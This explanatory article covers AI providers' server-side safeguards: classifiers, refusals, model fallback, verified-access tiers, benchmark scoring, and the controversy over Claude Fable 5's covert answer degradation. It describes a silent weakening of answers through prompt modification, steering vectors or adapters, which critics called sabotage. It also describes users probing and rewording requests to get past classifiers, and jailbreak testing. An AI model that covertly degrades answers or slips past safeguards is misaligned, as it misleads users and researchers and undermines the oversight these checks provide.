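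A model can also accurately repeat a false statement from its system prompt. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user complains that GPT-5.4 gives June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff and cites its system prompt. Someone else in the thread got the model to produce news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, so the June 2024 date was probably wrong, but the model may have accurately copied an outdated line in the prompt. Another forum user saw the same date from GPT-5.5 and suspected that OpenAI had secretly swapped in an older model. A reply in *Stealth Model Swap?* suggests instead that the model either made the date up or, more likely, took it from a system prompt.

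Token counts can help detect hidden instructions without relying on what the model says about them. APIs commonly report the number of input tokens. If a developer sends a question of 10 tokens and the provider reports 90, something has added 80. But the markers around each message and the descriptions of tools also use tokens, so the developer has to subtract those first. If the provider leaves its own text out of the count, the total will look normal however long the hidden prompt is. Even a clear surplus shows only the length of the added text, so 80 tokens of formatting instructions look the same as an 80-token ban on writing exploits. Statistical comparison of the model's answers can provide further evidence.

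## Server-side classifiers, refusals and model switching

An instruction added on the server works only if the model follows it, but a safety classifier can stop an answer whatever the main model does. Users may see a refusal, a delay, a switch to another model or, after repeated flags, the loss of access to a model.

### How a classifier screens a request

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor that checks prompts, tool calls and the model's output. The first stage is a fast classifier that detects only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second, slower model reasons about the content and places it in one of OpenAI's risk categories.

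"Low-risk dual use" means legitimate or educational security work that someone could misuse. "High-risk dual use" includes complex exploitation and large-scale scanning that do not involve stealing data or deploying malware. "Harmful actions" include creating malware, stealing credentials and destroying data on other people's systems.

The developer's password script would probably reach the second stage, since it is plainly about security. The category would then depend on whose login page it is, which the second model has to infer from the conversation. Trying common passwords on one's own test server looks like low-risk work, but running the same script against a stranger's server is a step towards stealing credentials.

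Requests in the same category can have different outcomes. OpenAI gave logged-in users access to high-risk dual-use capabilities by default, but frequent users had to verify their identity to keep that access. It also trained the main model to answer such requests as helpfully as it could while leaving out high-risk details. A vague answer about an exploit may therefore result from training rather than a block.

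A provider that streams answers must also decide how much the user may see before a check is complete. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer partway through, the user may already have read the beginning, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the partial text. If a user may be violating OpenAI's policies, OpenAI can delay the whole answer while it runs further checks. The user waits longer, but sees no text if the checks fail.

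OpenAI later added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). These classifiers examine the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI also improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. The same sentence could therefore pass for one user and trigger a flag for another who had asked a series of related questions.

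### Thresholds and false positives

A classifier typically produces a score, and the provider chooses the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is the share of prohibited content that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set the first stage's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in data representative of real traffic. Content that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The most dangerous content may be easier to recognize than the rest, so the first stage could miss well under 10% of it, but OpenAI gives no separate figure.

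OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately difficult material, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Cybersecurity experts labelled each example by hand. The monitor caught 77.8% of the prohibited content in user prompts, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. In the model's responses, it caught 88.8%, and 24.1% of its flags were correct.

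OpenAI chose high recall and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work. These figures do not measure how often this happens in normal use, where most requests are much easier to classify. They also do not include the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct even though 99% of harmless requests pass. Most developers would rarely see a false positive, but a security tester could see many because the tester's harmless requests look much more like attacks.

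Anthropic says its classifiers trigger Fable 5's fallback in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags. It is also an average across all kinds of users, so the fallback could trigger much more often for a security team.

### Refusals on Anthropic's API

Anthropic's API marks a classifier refusal by setting the response's `stop_reason` field to `refusal`. The response still has HTTP status code 200, which indicates a successful request. A developer who monitors only errors would therefore miss these refusals, even if there were many.

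A second field, `stop_details`, gives the category and a short explanation. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation can change, so programs should not rely on it. A separate help page describes how Anthropic's apps handle flagged requests to Opus 5.5, and the table combines the two accounts.

| Category | What the request might involve | Charge if the block comes before any output | What the apps do if Opus 5.5 is selected |
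|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or exploit development | No | Switch to Opus 4.8 |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes | Switch to Opus 5 |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes | Switch to Opus 5 |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes | Block the request |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No | Not specified |
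| null | No named category | No | Not specified |

Two of these categories have little to do with dangerous requests in the usual sense. The restriction on competing models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic lists the rule on internal reasoning under "distillation", which generally means training one model on another's output.

A developer can trigger the rule on reasoning by accident. Many programs ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer, and that request can be in a system prompt or tool description that the end user never sees. A user who asks an ordinary question could then get a refusal because of how the program is built. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result instead. It recommends no fallback for this category, so the developer needs to change the prompt.

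Refusals can also affect later messages, because the client resends the flagged text with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the flagged turn, or clear the conversation, since the refusals will otherwise continue. A developer who asks a harmless question after a blocked one may get a second refusal and wrongly conclude that the new question caused it.

Anthropic charges for some refusals even when the model writes nothing. The company says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations of a request to find the limits of the biology classifier pays for each attempt. The charge also applies when the classifier mistakenly blocks a biologist's legitimate question.

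As of September 2026, the charges apply to the three categories where Anthropic found the lowest false-positive rates. The company therefore considers its cybersecurity classifier more prone to mistakes than its biology classifier, though it does not publish either rate here. If a block comes after the answer has started, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category. Every refusal also counts towards the customer's rate limits, which cap how much they can send in a given time.

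### Switching to another model

In Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, automatic switching is on by default for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a classifier flags a request that qualifies for fallback, the app sends the request to a less capable model, displays a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The app stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose another model.

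These notices apply to the current safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The safeguards on developing competing models have already changed once. According to the changelog of the Fable 5 system card, an earlier version of the card described their initial form.

On the API, developers have to request fallback. The simplest way is to set the `fallbacks` parameter to `default`, which lets Anthropic choose another model based on the category of the refusal. Developers can instead name up to three models for the server to try in order. Anthropic publishes which models developers may name for each requested model, but not which one default routing will choose. It can also change its recommendations without any change to the developer's program.

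Fallback does not cover ordinary failures such as overload. If the fallback model is too busy, the developer gets the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly. Server-side fallback is not available for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, or for requests sent in batches. A coding agent that starts other agents must set up fallback for each one separately, so the main agent may get an answer from another model while one of the agents it started gets a refusal.

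Developers can also set up the retry in their own software with code from Anthropic. The refusal still comes from the server, but the developer can read the code that selects the next model. This works on any platform, including those without server-side fallback.

When server-side fallback occurs, the response contains a marker that identifies the model that declined, the model that took over and the category. The response's `model` field identifies the model that produced the final answer. `usage.iterations` lists each attempt with its token counts. The main token count covers only the attempt that produced the final answer, so developers need `usage.iterations` to reconcile a bill.

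Streaming makes it harder to tell which model wrote an answer. The first message in a stream names the model that starts the answer. If a classifier stops that model partway, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. A program that records only the first message would credit the whole answer to the first model. Without streaming, the server drops the unfinished text, and the fallback model starts from the beginning.

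After a switch, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, it can send later turns of the same conversation directly to that model if the developer's requests include fallback. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To identify the conversation, the server stores a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint) of its opening part rather than the text itself.

Suppose the developer's password script triggers a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and the developer then asks for a clearer variable name. Opus 4.8 may answer that request too, even though only the earlier text calls for a safeguard. The second response has no fallback marker because no model declined on that turn, but its `model` field and usage record show that Opus 4.8 wrote it. This sticky routing is not guaranteed, so the next turn could go back to Fable 5.

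### How OpenAI changed its checks on Codex

The February 2026 rerouting from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 applied mostly at the account level, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might sometimes affect people doing work unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only the newest test version of the Codex command-line client displayed a notice, but OpenAI promised to add one to the other clients within days. It also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

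For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described a different procedure. Codex displays a message that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. The answer continues if it passes the checks. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown" and may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that does not use these checks. OpenAI said this control would not silently switch models.

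If OpenAI's systems found many potentially risky requests in an account's recent activity, the checks could still run on every request to two of the GPT-5.6 models, even those about other subjects. For example, a developer's security work one week could delay help with a date format the next. OpenAI also planned to apply these checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so activity in one could slow down responses in the other.

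By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a shorter version of the same help page, no longer mentioned account-level checks or the faster model. This is weak evidence that the practice had ended, since OpenAI could have simplified the page without changing its systems. In November 2026, OpenAI still listed rerouting to a fallback model among the safety messages that users might see. OpenAI therefore seems to have added the new checks without fully replacing rerouting.

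According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it can make the model's refusals more conservative for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same weights can then refuse a request from one account and answer it for another, without a classifier blocking anything. A decision on the server determines who gets the stricter behaviour, but OpenAI does not explain how the server passes that decision to the model.

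Another monitor for Astra checks for unauthorized actions by the model rather than misuse by the user. If it pauses a task in Codex or ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. On the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these interruptions can affect legitimate long-running work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Penalties for accounts and organizations

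OpenAI applies different safeguards in the API than in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to a model. Further requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. OpenAI does not publish the thresholds, but its appeal instructions mention a seven-day period.

The `cyber_policy` code can have another meaning for customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI does not store. OpenAI also checks their requests individually, so the code may mean that a single request looked suspicious and the next may work.

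A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API can attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to each request. OpenAI recommends deriving the code from the user's email address or account name in a way that doesn't reveal either. If one user causes problems, OpenAI can restrict that user after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend access for the whole organization, and thousands of customers could lose a feature because of one person.

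For biology and chemistry, OpenAI describes a similar process with harsher penalties for individuals. An organization that repeatedly reaches a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to GPT-5. If a clear violation is linked to one user, OpenAI can block that user's identifier from its models, and says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers.

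### One request from three accounts

Providers use identity checks because the text of a security request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The user might want to fix the flaws or exploit them. The user's identity gives the provider some evidence of intent, though a verified professional can still misuse a tool.

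In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each level permits. Defense Access is for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and Red Team Access is for authorized attacks on an organization's systems. Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

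Suppose three people have the same version of Claude Code and choose Opus 5.5. Each asks it to run an authorized penetration test of their company's test server and write a working exploit for any flaw it finds. Their clients send the same safety instruction, which permits authorized penetration tests, but the likely outcomes differ.

| Account | Who can have it | Security work it is meant for | Likely outcome |
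|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer with access to the model | Secure coding and scanning source code for flaws | A classifier may flag the request, and Claude Code then switches to Opus 4.8 by default |
| Defense Access | Verified individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities | The full test goes beyond this level, so a flag is still likely |
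| Red Team Access | Verified organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | The request is permitted, so Opus 5.5 should normally do the work |

The boundary between the two verified levels is unclear. Someone with Defense Access may be allowed to ask Claude only to confirm that a known flaw is real, because that level covers validating vulnerabilities. Anthropic warns that even with Red Team Access, classifiers may block permitted work and the model may refuse it. A request to overload the server until it fails would still be prohibited at every level.

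A company's approval also does not guarantee that a particular employee has access. An administrator assigns access to roles on an Enterprise plan, and to workspaces in Anthropic's console for API customers, so two colleagues at an approved company can get different answers. If a company with Red Team Access exceeds the limit of 75 users, the console removes special access from every workspace until the number comes down. A tester could therefore start getting refusals because an administrator added a new colleague, even though neither the client nor the model has changed.

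Even two ordinary accounts outside the program may get different results, because Anthropic considers account trust signals that it does not list. The text the model reads can matter as much as the account. If one of the three test servers returns a page full of exploit code, a classifier may flag that text even though the users typed the same request. Verification changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a biology classifier could still block a penetration tester whose target is a laboratory's database.

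Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the program now includes that model. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access no longer permits long-lived API keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself to the API. Anthropic's help page on model switching still had a note that Opus 5.5 was outside the program after the program's page listed it as included.

OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak, with two levels named Blue and Red. Blue is for defensive work, and Red adds authorized offensive work and specialized cyber models. Approval has no effect until someone turns Daybreak on. In the Codex app, the user does this with a switch that is off by default. The switch's presence in the client shows that another level exists, but it does nothing for users OpenAI has not approved.

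Daybreak's effect also depends on the model. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.2 Sol, which need Red. A security analyst with Blue access who upgrades might see more refusals and conclude that the newer model is more cautious, when the difference could come entirely from the access rules.

Cloud hosts add another source of variation, since many customers reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from several companies, Anthropic limits its verification program to customers with an exemption from data retention. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the program requires by default. The same penetration tester, with the same employer and client, could therefore qualify for Red Team Access through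 Anthropic's own API but not through Bedrock.

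## Whether users are told: the Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that could weaken an answer without telling the user. The company abandoned the secrecy within two days, after angry protests from AI researchers. The dispute was about how much a provider should tell users about the limits it applies on its servers, and "telling users" can mean several things.

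### Four things a provider can disclose

A provider can publish one document telling all users that a rule exists and what it covers. But it has to tell users with each answer whether it applied the rule and what the rule changed, because that differs from request to request.

| What the user receives | That a rule exists | What it covers | That it acted on this request | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
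| Labelled fallback | Yes | In outline | Yes | In part: the user learns which model answered, but not what the first model would have written |
| Unexplained refusal | Only by inference | No | Only by inference, since the model may have refused because of its training | Yes, since there is no answer |
| Silent intervention that the provider has described in public | Yes | In outline | No | In general terms only |
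| Silent intervention that the provider has never mentioned | No | No | No | No |

Suppose an engineer at a small AI company asks why a training run on several hundred chips is slower than it should be. If the assistant refuses without explanation, the engineer knows the question is unanswered and can ask elsewhere. A silent intervention is more helpful than a refusal but more likely to mislead, because the engineer gets an answer that looks complete and has no particular reason to doubt it.

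Fable 5's hidden safeguard belongs in the third row. Anthropic had publicly disclosed the safeguard, so anyone who worked on AI could suspect that it had affected their answers, but they received no notice that would let them check.

### What Anthropic disclosed on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. In its launch post, Anthropic described new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It said flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 and promised to tell the user each time. Anthropic described the safeguard on AI development only in the system card.

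Anthropic has since removed that passage, but Willison (2026) copied much of it the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), working on infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing specialized chips.

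For these requests, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead limit Fable 5's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted more of the passage, in which Anthropic said that it expected little other effect on the model's behaviour and that Claude would still respond helpfully.

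Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the interventions would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, which would lower the share. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate, because affected users were not notified.

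Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, reproduced Anthropic's reasons in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The company was concerned that Claude could help other developers build powerful AI faster, and that they might lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic also argued that using a technical safeguard to enforce its existing ban on developing competing models would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the ban.

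Anthropic later also gave a national security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. The company did not want Claude to erode that advantage, for instance by optimizing chips that adversaries had developed.

Some press reports misdescribed the measure. WinBuzzer (2026) called it an anti-distillation safeguard, but distillation had its own classifier, with a labelled switch to Opus 4.8 from the day of release. The hidden safeguard targeted people who wanted Claude's help with the engineering, not those collecting its answers as training data. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the original measure as a switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic had expressly ruled that out in the card.

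### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named the three methods as examples and did not say which it used at launch. In the revised card, it describes the original safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning that they changed how the model worked while it handled a request.

The simplest method is prompt modification, in which the server rewrites the request or adds an instruction to it. For the engineer with the slow training run, the server might add a line telling the model to keep any advice on distributed training general. As with other server-added instructions, the model may fail to follow this one or may repeat it to a user who asks.

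A steering vector changes the numbers that a language model computes from text, but not the text itself. The model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. To make a steering vector, engineers can run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as expert and vague answers to the same technical questions, and average the activations for each set. Subtracting the expert average from the vague one gives a list of numbers, *v*, that points roughly from expert answers towards vague ones.

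When a flagged request arrives, the server adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *h* at a chosen layer:

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

The multiplier *α* sets the strength. At zero, the model works as usual. A moderate value makes its answers vaguer, and a very large one can make them incoherent. The vector *v* may also carry other differences between the two sets of text, so a vector meant to weaken advice on training infrastructure could affect ordinary programming too.

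Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which can change all its weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of numbers and leaves the original weights as they were. In a common version, low-rank adaptation, engineers take a grid of weights *W* and train two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Engineers could train this addition, called an adapter, on weak answers about one subject. The provider can then keep a single copy of the main model and apply the adapter only to flagged requests.

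An adapter therefore has features of both training and server-side constraints. Its effect comes from training, like that of a trained refusal, but the provider can turn it on or off for each request. Neither an adapter nor a steering vector adds text to the prompt, so the model has no hidden instruction to repeat.

Anthropic reports that early prototypes of its safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5. The company then monitored the model's output and internal activity for signs of distress, and found no increase with the version it launched compared with the model without safeguards. This monitoring did not test whether answers on unrelated subjects stayed equally accurate, which most users would want to know.

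### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the criticism came from both open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling" because Anthropic had imposed it "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage".

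By the end of June 10, Anthropic had apologized. It told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible. It gave a longer explanation on X through its developer account, ClaudeDevs, in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company also told users how to report mistaken flags.

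Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. According to the changelog, Anthropic rewrote the main description around a classifier with visible fallback. It removed a footnote about how aligned the model was under the old safeguards and deleted the word "further" from another passage because these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the rest. It kept the account of the prototypes but labeled it as describing the initial version.

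The rewritten description omits the three methods and the 0.03% estimate. Readers of the current card can learn that Anthropic changed the safeguard, but they have to rely on copies by Willison, Lambert and others for the original wording.

### The argument for hiding the safeguard

Anthropic defended its original reasoning even as it apologized. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with the decision, filled in some of the steps. The argument runs roughly as follows:

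1. If users can see when a safeguard acts, they can find out which requests trigger it.
2. People with prohibited aims will use this knowledge to reword their requests.
3. To withstand rewording, a visible safeguard has to cover more than the requests the provider wants to stop.
4. Wider coverage catches more harmless requests.
5. A hidden safeguard does not give this signal, so it can be narrow.

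Anthropic concluded that a hidden safeguard would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

A notice clearly helps people probe a safeguard, because they can send variations of a request until the notice stops appearing. In one of Anthropic's tests, described in the launch post, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a simple offensive cybersecurity task, and it restarted or went back whenever the safeguards blocked it. An attacker has to recognize a block to use this method.

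There is thin evidence that ordinary users also reword their requests. Mowshowitz quotes one who claimed that Fable 5 would help with interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) if he wrote "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve". Another had removed every mention of adversaries from their work. Mowshowitz presumes that these people were mostly joking or guessing, and neither user gives evidence that the rewording changed how Fable 5 responded.

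The argument that a visible safeguard must also be broad is weaker. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers were visible, and participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a general way past the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. A visible safeguard can therefore withstand a good deal of probing. But Anthropic had deliberately made these classifiers cautious, so the result does not show that a narrow one would have held up as well.

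Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the company then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, after which biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users could see the fallback both before and after the change, so visibility cannot explain most of the block's original breadth. Anthropic had released the model before it had time to build a more precise classifier.

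The same may be true of the safeguard on AI development, since Anthropic said in its apology that robust safeguards take time to get right. If so, Anthropic could have released the model later instead of choosing between a hidden, narrow safeguard and a visible, broad one. It says that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

The claim that the hidden safeguard was narrow depends on Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. Neither this estimate nor the figure of under 5% for the visible classifiers is a false-positive rate. The two also can't be compared directly, because one is a share of traffic and the other a share of sessions, and they cover different subjects.

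Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find. Users who see an unwarranted switch to Opus 4.8 can report it, and Anthropic says such reports help it tune the classifiers. If the safeguard only made an answer slightly worse, they wouldn't know there was anything to report. Anthropic could still have reviewed samples of flagged requests, but without the judgement of the users, who knew what they were trying to do.

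The safeguard was not fully secret either. Any competitor who read the system card knew that Fable 5 might give weakened answers about training infrastructure, and could compare its answers with another model's. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but doing so gave up some of the advantage that secrecy was supposed to bring.

### The argument for telling users

If the engineer with the slow training run receives a deliberately mediocre suggestion without being told, the company might spend weeks on it or rent more chips than it needs. With a notice, the engineer could try another model or consult a colleague. Anthropic expected Claude to still respond helpfully, which makes this problem worse, because a polite and partly useful answer is more convincing than an obviously bad one. No one has documented a loss of this kind. The hidden version lasted less than two days, and anyone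 it affected would have had trouble finding out.

Silent changes also spoil research, because a researcher who compares Fable 5 with other models on machine-learning tasks needs to know whether the scores belong to the full model or a weakened one. Soroush Fadaeimanesh, replying to the ClaudeDevs thread, wrote that researchers couldn't tell while the safeguard was silent, but that people running evaluations could now filter results by the model that had served each prompt. This objection is strong even if the safeguard affected only 0.03% of all traffic, because an evaluation about building AI would consist largely of the requests that the safeguard was designed to detect.

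The damage to trust can spread beyond the affected requests. Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best available model in his own field, and he described a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him as "categorically misaligned AI". He had no such objection to the visible safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, which could be frustrating but which he considered consistent and within Anthropic's rights. He asked why AI research did not simply have the same kind of classifier. After Anthropic introduced one, he credited the company for acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore the trust it had broken.

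Mowshowitz thought hidden interventions on 0.03% of requests would be far more disruptive than visible ones on 0.3% if users worry about 3% of their requests and 10% or even 50% of organizations share the worry. The 3%, 10% and 50% figures are illustrative. With a visible switch, the user at worst gets Opus 4.8, which he considered a good model. He saw many people on X confidently claim that the true rate must be much higher than 0.03%, which is some evidence that users do worry.

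He was also more sympathetic to Anthropic than most critics. He thought it had legitimate reasons to keep its best model from helping competitors, and he praised the quick reversal, though he was less impressed by the explanation. He pointed out that every AI company inhibits some outputs in ways users cannot see, such as by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. The comparison is partly fair, but a trained inhibition is part of the model that everyone uses, and outsiders can study it by repeating the same request, whereas Anthropic's safeguard could turn on for one request and off for a similar one.

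Several other objections were to the restriction itself, so telling users about it does not resolve them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. He argued that this would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. He proposed that the leading lab stop using its best model for frontier AI and let everyone else use it. The frontier, he wrote, would then by definition not advance. His reasoning holds only until someone else uses the model to overtake the leader.

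Ball's criticism concerned both secrecy and motive. He wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic's motives overlap, because a rule against helping less careful developers also protects its business. Users can tell from notices when the rule is applied, but not which motive mattered more. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but said dropping this category of refusals altogether would be much better.

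### Whether false positives rose

Anthropic warned in its apology that the change would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers. It has not published false-positive rates for requests about AI development before and after the change, so there is no direct way to check whether they rose. The day after the card's revision, Tech Jack Solutions reported that developers were concerned about false positives on ordinary backend work and on software built around language models, but it could not say how often these false positives occurred.

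More complaints would also be poor evidence of more mistakes, because complaints would have risen even if Anthropic had kept the same classifier. Before the change, a harmless request that triggered the safeguard led to a weaker answer without notice, whereas afterwards it led to a visible switch.

Much of the evidence on Fable 5's false positives concerns subjects other than AI development. In a small test by seconds0, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Osmani, a software developer, reported that a statistics calculator for clinical trial data also got him switched to Opus. These cases show that the visible classifiers could be far too broad, but they are not evidence of how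 the safeguard on AI development changed in June.

False positives did hurt Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The same September report says that cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 system card that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

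By September 2026, Anthropic's billing rules placed the AI development classifier among those with the lowest false-positive rates. This is the best available clue, and it is consistent with either a small rise in false positives in June or a larger one that Anthropic had since corrected.

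## What a test of a deployed assistant measures

When evaluators ran benchmarks on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5 answered most of the tasks. On the rest, they got either a refusal or an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, depending on their settings. The score for "Fable 5" on one science test was 93% or 56%, depending on how the evaluator treated the tasks Fable 5 didn't answer.

### Three objects of measurement

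A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. When a safety classifier flags some of the tasks, the score can measure three different things.

| What the evaluator measures | What happens to a flagged task | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | The model attempts it, because the classifiers are off | How dangerous could the model be if its safeguards failed? |
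| The model with safeguards, with refusals counted as failures | It scores zero | How much of the work will this model do itself? |
| The deployed service with fallback | Another model attempts it, and that answer counts | What does a user receive? |

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 30 of them. The main model gets 56 of the other 70 right. It would get 24 of the flagged 30 right if the classifiers were off, but the fallback model answers those instead and gets 15 right. The correct score is then 80% for the model without safeguards, 56% for the model with refusals counted as failures, and 71% for the deployed service.

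In general, let *r* be the share of tasks flagged and *a* the main model's success rate on the tasks it answers. On the flagged tasks, let *b* be the fallback model's success rate and *c* the rate the main model would have achieved with the classifiers off. The scores are then:

- without safeguards: (1 − *r*)*a* + *rc*
- with refusals counted as failures: (1 − *r*)*a*
- with fallback: (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*

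The difference between the last two is *rb*, the share of all tasks that the main model refused and the fallback model got right. For a user with fallback, the safeguards lower the share of tasks answered correctly by *r*(*c* − *b*), which is 9 points in the example. An outside evaluator can measure *r*, *a* and *b*, but measuring *c* requires the model with its classifiers off. For Fable 5, that model was Mythos 5, which the public could not access.

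Turning off the classifiers does not remove the refusals the model learned in training. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic says outside testers may receive versions with or without harmlessness training. The choice matters for a test of what a thief could do with stolen weights, because the thief can try to train the refusals away.

### Two scores for the same answers

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's tests of the model through Anthropic's API at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model reason more before it answers. Fable 5 refused many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI set Opus 4.8 to handle whatever Fable 5 declined. The fallback mainly affected four benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

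Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Fable 5's rank fell from second to 94th.

If both scores come from the same answers, as the article's account suggests, the 37.6-point gap is *rb*, the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. The refusal rate is therefore at least 37.6%, and higher if Opus 4.8 got any of the refused questions wrong. It can't be above 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the questions correctly without help.

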